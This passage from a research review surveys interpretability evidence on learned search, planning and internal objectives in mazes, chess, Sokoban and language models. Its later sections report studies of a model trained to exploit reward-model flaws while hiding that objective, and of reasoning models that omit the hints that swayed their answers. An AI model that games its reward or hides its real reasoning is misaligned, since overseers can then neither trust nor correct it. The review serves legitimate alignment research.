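These arguments all concern what happens inside a network, but a reader of Hudson's post pointed out that a language model can already search in the text it writes. A model that is asked to list ten options, rate them and choose the best is carrying out babble-and-prune. The reader expected that if general AI arrived within a few years, it would rely on this kind of search, and thought a hidden search within a single forward pass was much less likely.

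Models that write long reasoning before they answer have made this objection stronger. Over many forward passes, they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. After OpenAI released its o-series of reasoning models, one commenter found it ironic that Shah had dismissed search as inefficient. Shah stood by the comment and wrote that getting better results by thinking longer is very different from having an explicitly represented goal that someone could replace. Shah seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal, and was uncertain whether a superintelligence would.

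Another participant argued that search in text would be easy to retarget, since a user could change the prompt or the program that scores the answers. Shah agreed that this would hold for systems in the near future. But if it remained true up to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to be a problem. Retargeting an internal search process is meant for cases where the model has an aim that the prompt doesn't control.

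Written reasoning may not reveal such an aim. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a hint to the answer in the prompt. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

When a model writes down ten options, a reader can follow how it compares them but can't see how it chose those ten, because that happened inside its forward passes. Shah's point about proposed plans applies here too, since most of the narrowing may have happened before the model wrote the first option.

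### Looking for the objective directly

If the objective is what matters, researchers could try to find it without first finding search. An early attempt, *Trying to isolate objectives*, looked for the structure in a reinforcement-learning model that corresponds to the model's objective. Its author admitted on publishing it that much of the approach had not been thought out well enough.

Paul Colognese gave a fuller version of the idea in *High-level interpretability* (September 2023). Colognese defined an internal objective as the criterion that a system's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. The mechanism can be search, heuristics or a mixture. By this definition, a thermostat has an internal objective, because it uses a stored temperature to decide whether to turn on the heating.

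Colognese tested this on networks that steer a mouse through pictures of mazes. One had learned to steer it to a piece of cheese and another to the top-right corner, while a third had random settings and no training. If an objective has to contain information about its target, probes should find the cheese's location more easily in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in those of the other two, and they did. In mazes that also contained a red gem, probes could find the cheese and the mouse in the cheese-seeking network's later layers, but they found the gem only about as well as they did in the untrained network.

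Colognese then sketched a simple detector. An overseer records a network's activations in 1,500 mazes, trains probes for the cheese and the gem, and predicts that the network is pursuing whichever object the probes find more easily. The overseer must know the possible objectives in advance. The detector also failed for the network that headed for the top-right corner, because all the networks kept track of that corner.

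A worse limitation is that the detector cannot distinguish going to the cheese from avoiding it, since both require knowing where the cheese is. The philosopher David Chalmers describes the general problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A method that finds only the concept of war cannot show whether an AI believes that a war has broken out or has war as a goal, and the difference matters a great deal.

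The probe scores also needed reinterpretation. Colognese had treated them as a measure of how much information about the cheese each layer contained, until a commenter, Nora, pointed out that the original picture always contains at least as much. Later layers can only lose information from it. A probe measures how easily it can use the information, and a network may make information easy to read for reasons unrelated to its objective.

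To narrow down where to look for the objective, Colognese wanted to find the part of the network that selects actions. There was no method for finding that part, so the experiments relied on a guess that it would be in the middle or later layers. Colognese referred readers to "Searching for Search" for ideas on how to find it. A researcher who tries to avoid the problem of finding search may therefore still face much of it.

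Anthropic had more success with a different approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers first trained a language model on documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It went on to exploit others that the second stage had never rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

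Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective. They used searches of the training data, tricks to make the model reveal the objective, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, didn't find the objective.

None of the teams had to identify a search process, which is the best evidence that researchers can uncover a model's objective without determining how the model pursues it. But Anthropic had trained the objective into the model using documents that described it, and the successful teams could search those documents. An objective that emerged by accident would probably not be described in the training data this way.

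### Recent opinion on finding objectives

By late 2025, one of the leading interpretability groups, at Google DeepMind, had given up trying to understand networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the group would move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI, and would use measurable tasks to check its progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained the change partly by citing Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which the simple method of adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex ones.

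The change is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find a complete search algorithm and read off its target, but researchers still want to detect hidden goals. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists this among the safety problems that the pragmatic work could help with, using lightweight tools such as probes. Chalmers also thought partial progress on reading an AI's beliefs and goals should be possible.

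Wentworth has kept the more ambitious aim. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, the final steps are still to look through an AI's concepts for a good target and retarget the search. But the theory this requires is unfinished, and Wentworth called the question of how networks represent the structure of the world "wide open". A commenter doubted that even a finished theory would be enough, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, and an AI might have no natural version of them to use as the target.

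## What experiments have found since 2022

### Mazes and graphs

Ivanitskiy's maze project produced *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, by Spies, Edwards, Ivanitskiy and colleagues (2024). The paper studied two six-layer transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. In the text that describes a maze, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells. Some attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) in the first layer gather both cells of a pair at the semicolon, so the model's activations contain the maze's connections, one at each semicolon.

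The team used sparse autoencoders to find features for single connections in the maze, then switched these features on and off. Switching on the feature for a connection that the maze didn't have could make the model take a path through the wall. This worked in only 35% of cases in one of the two models, and adding connections generally worked better than removing them. The models clearly have a map and use it, but a heuristic would need a map too, and the experiments don't show how the models get from the map to a path.

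In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) did work out how a transformer finds the path, on a simpler problem. Their small transformers read a graph, given as a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a route to the goal. Randomly generated graphs were poor training data because the goal was usually only a step or two away. When the team balanced the data so that long routes were as common as short ones and shortcut strategies didn't help, a six-layer model became almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 points.

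To work out the model's method, they disturbed the attention weights one at a time and traced which ones mattered. Each point's token stores the set of points reachable from it. Suppose A connects to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. A's token first records that A leads to B, and C's token records that C leads to D. In the next layer, A's token copies B's record and adds C to its set, while C's token copies D's record and adds E. In the layer after that, A's token copies C's record, so its set now includes E. The distance covered can double at every layer, and the model does this for all points at once. This method accounted for almost all the examples they examined in the trained models, and they didn't find it in an untrained one.

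This is search in the broad sense, since the model narrows the possible next steps to one that leads to the goal. The search is wide and shallow, the kind that a fixed number of layers allows. But the model never generates a complete route and scores it, so a researcher looking for candidate routes in its activations would probably have missed this search.

The method was also hard to learn. With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Larger models didn't learn the task more reliably on graphs of 31 points. Letting the model write out its steps made the task easier, but the model still struggled on larger graphs. Even the successful runs needed data designed to make heuristics useless, the condition under which Vendrov had expected search to appear. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) has since used mathematical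 proof to study whether training can find such a method.

### Chess

Leela Chess Zero is a better test of what ordinary training produces, because its developers built it to win at chess, not to help researchers. It normally combines a neural network with a handwritten tree search. Jenner and colleagues switched off the tree search and studied the network alone, a transformer with 109 million parameters that is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Unlike Conjecture's model, it receives the current position directly and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers have a good idea where to look for information about a particular move.

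"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for the h4 square should influence whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the team made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. On average, patching the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square they had changed, the most important other square had less than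 a third of that effect on the log odds.

The network also has an attention head that often copies information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect comparable to a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move's destination from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

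This is strong evidence of look-ahead, at least in difficult puzzles that Leela solves. It isn't evidence that Leela searches by comparing lines, because the team followed only the correct line in each puzzle and said they had not tested for others.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) did test for other lines, using 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led Leela to choose the other, so the network seems to represent both. This is the best evidence so far that Leela considers alternatives, but it doesn't show how Leela chooses between them, since two learned patterns could compete for the same move without any real comparison. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, though the probe's accuracy there was low.

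p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, thought patterns could explain even the look-ahead results. A chess player can recognize a combination in which a knight must later be able to reach a certain square, without working through the moves. A network that had learned many such patterns would also have important activations on the squares of future moves.

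p.b. tested this on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. Such problems are unlike ordinary games, so memorized patterns should help less. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of them. But it solved deeper checkmates more often than shallow ones, which is the reverse of what happens when people or search programs calculate. Leela's network also estimates who will win, and for the checkmates it solved it gave White only about a 40% chance, whatever the depth. A player who had seen the forced mate would have been nearly certain.

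A member of the chess team replied that these composed problems were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck, which is a fair objection. The team had tried to exclude lucky guesses from its own dataset by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But the same commenter thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and p.b. accepted that Leela might mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how general the mechanism is, which neither experiment measures directly.

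Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela's choice of moves. The current version of the paper identifies 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favors the correct move but the final output doesn't. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

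The team repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square still mattered, and a probe could decode the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. So the network did look ahead, but something in its later layers overrode the result. The late layers put more weight on safe play, which the team suspected was the cause. They changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

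This explanation doesn't fully account for the effects of steering. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right, so steering must do more than uncover solutions that were already present. Puzzles reward aggression, so making Leela more aggressive would be enough to improve its results. But random changes of the same size helped much less. The tests of look-ahead don't depend on steering, and they are enough to show that a researcher could find a working look-ahead mechanism and still predict the wrong move.

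### Sokoban

The most complete account of a learned planning process is *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). It studies a network that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in planner. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

The network's internal state contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. The team found that 59 channels record future movements, and named these path channels. A high number in a "push right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. Anyone who knows what the channels mean can read the plan from them without training a probe.

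The network starts its plan at both ends, marking likely moves next to the boxes and the targets. Learned connections then extend these fragments one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until they meet. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

If a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative numbers there. The same connections that extend paths carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. When two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one remains. The team demonstrated this on a level with two equally good routes, where both appeared at first but one soon disappeared. After the team cut the connections between the two directions, both routes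 stayed active.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%. In another test, they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

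This network comes closer than the others to search in the strict sense. It develops alternative paths, drops those that fail and selects among the rest. But its paths are fragments that grow and compete, and it doesn't score a list of finished plans.

Unlike a transformer, the network is also recurrent, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal state between runs. It goes through its three layers three times for each move, and it can keep improving its plan over several moves. The Sokoban result is therefore only weak evidence that a language model does anything similar within one forward pass.

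### Language models

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku could plan a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote that line. When the researchers changed the planned word, the model changed both the ending and the words leading up to it.

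Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a general test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that fits the word (backward planning). The second condition excludes many cases in which a probe can predict a later word but the model isn't preparing for it.

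They tried this on five Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should. The team found features for "accountant" inside that model, and switching them off made "an" less likely. Strengthening the corresponding features in the middle-sized models often corrected their mistakes, so those models seem to already have part of the mechanism.

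The models had more trouble planning for rhymes. When the researchers replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old line had. The models mostly didn't use the word they had to rhyme with until near the end of the line. The largest models occasionally seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night". Planning increased with size, so larger models may do more of it.

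Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that relying on a probe could easily have been misleading here. They studied the line break between the two lines of a couplet in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of samples at the best layer. That figure comes from five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%. Patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

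Each of these rhyme experiments concerns one planned word or sound. A model that chooses "rabbit" and writes towards it has a stored plan, but it may have reached that plan without considering any other word.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep track of alternatives to the answer they give. They trained small language models on graphs with two correct routes to the goal and one decoy route that shared no points with either. They then measured how much information a model's activations contained, before it began its answer, about the correct route it didn't take. On short routes, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about that route as about the decoy, but on longer routes only 1.45 times as much.

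So the models retain some information about the other solution. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured only statistical dependence and did not test whether the model uses this information. A model that computes which points can reach the goal, as the graph transformers do, would produce the same pattern without comparing the two complete routes.

### Evidence of an explicit objective

Most of these experiments were not designed to find an objective. In the maze and graph tasks, the prompt states the target, so the search is retargetable in the trivial sense that anyone can change the target by changing the prompt. This provides little evidence about a target that training has put inside a network.

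The Sokoban study has the strongest claim. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer and its path channels as something like a learned value function, in which targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them and the network chooses the option with the higher number. They could also compare this function with the real training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, whereas the path channels don't account for path length. The network still tends to choose short routes, because route fragments grow at a limited speed and those on a shorter route usually meet first. The team used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

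This result complicates attempts to read a network's objective from one place. The goal of getting boxes to targets can be read from the channels, but the preference for doing it quickly exists only in how the plan grows. Someone who read only the channels would conclude that distance didn't affect the network's choices, and would mispredict its behaviour. It is also debatable whether the network meets Hubinger's definition of a mesa-optimizer, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The numbers are evaluations of moves in a particular level, and the team did not isolate a general goal that someone could replace.

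The chess experiments fit Jenner's expectation that Leela has no compact representation of winning. But on the forgotten puzzles, the moves the network favours differ from its training target. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, so its caution there probably carries over from ordinary games. The researchers detected this caution by measuring which moves each layer favoured, without needing to find an objective.

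In the language models, researchers can locate the planned rhyme and sometimes replace it, which is a small example of retargeting. But the rhyme is a target for only one line of verse. Evidence about a language model's longer-lasting aims still comes from work such as Anthropic's hidden-objective audit.
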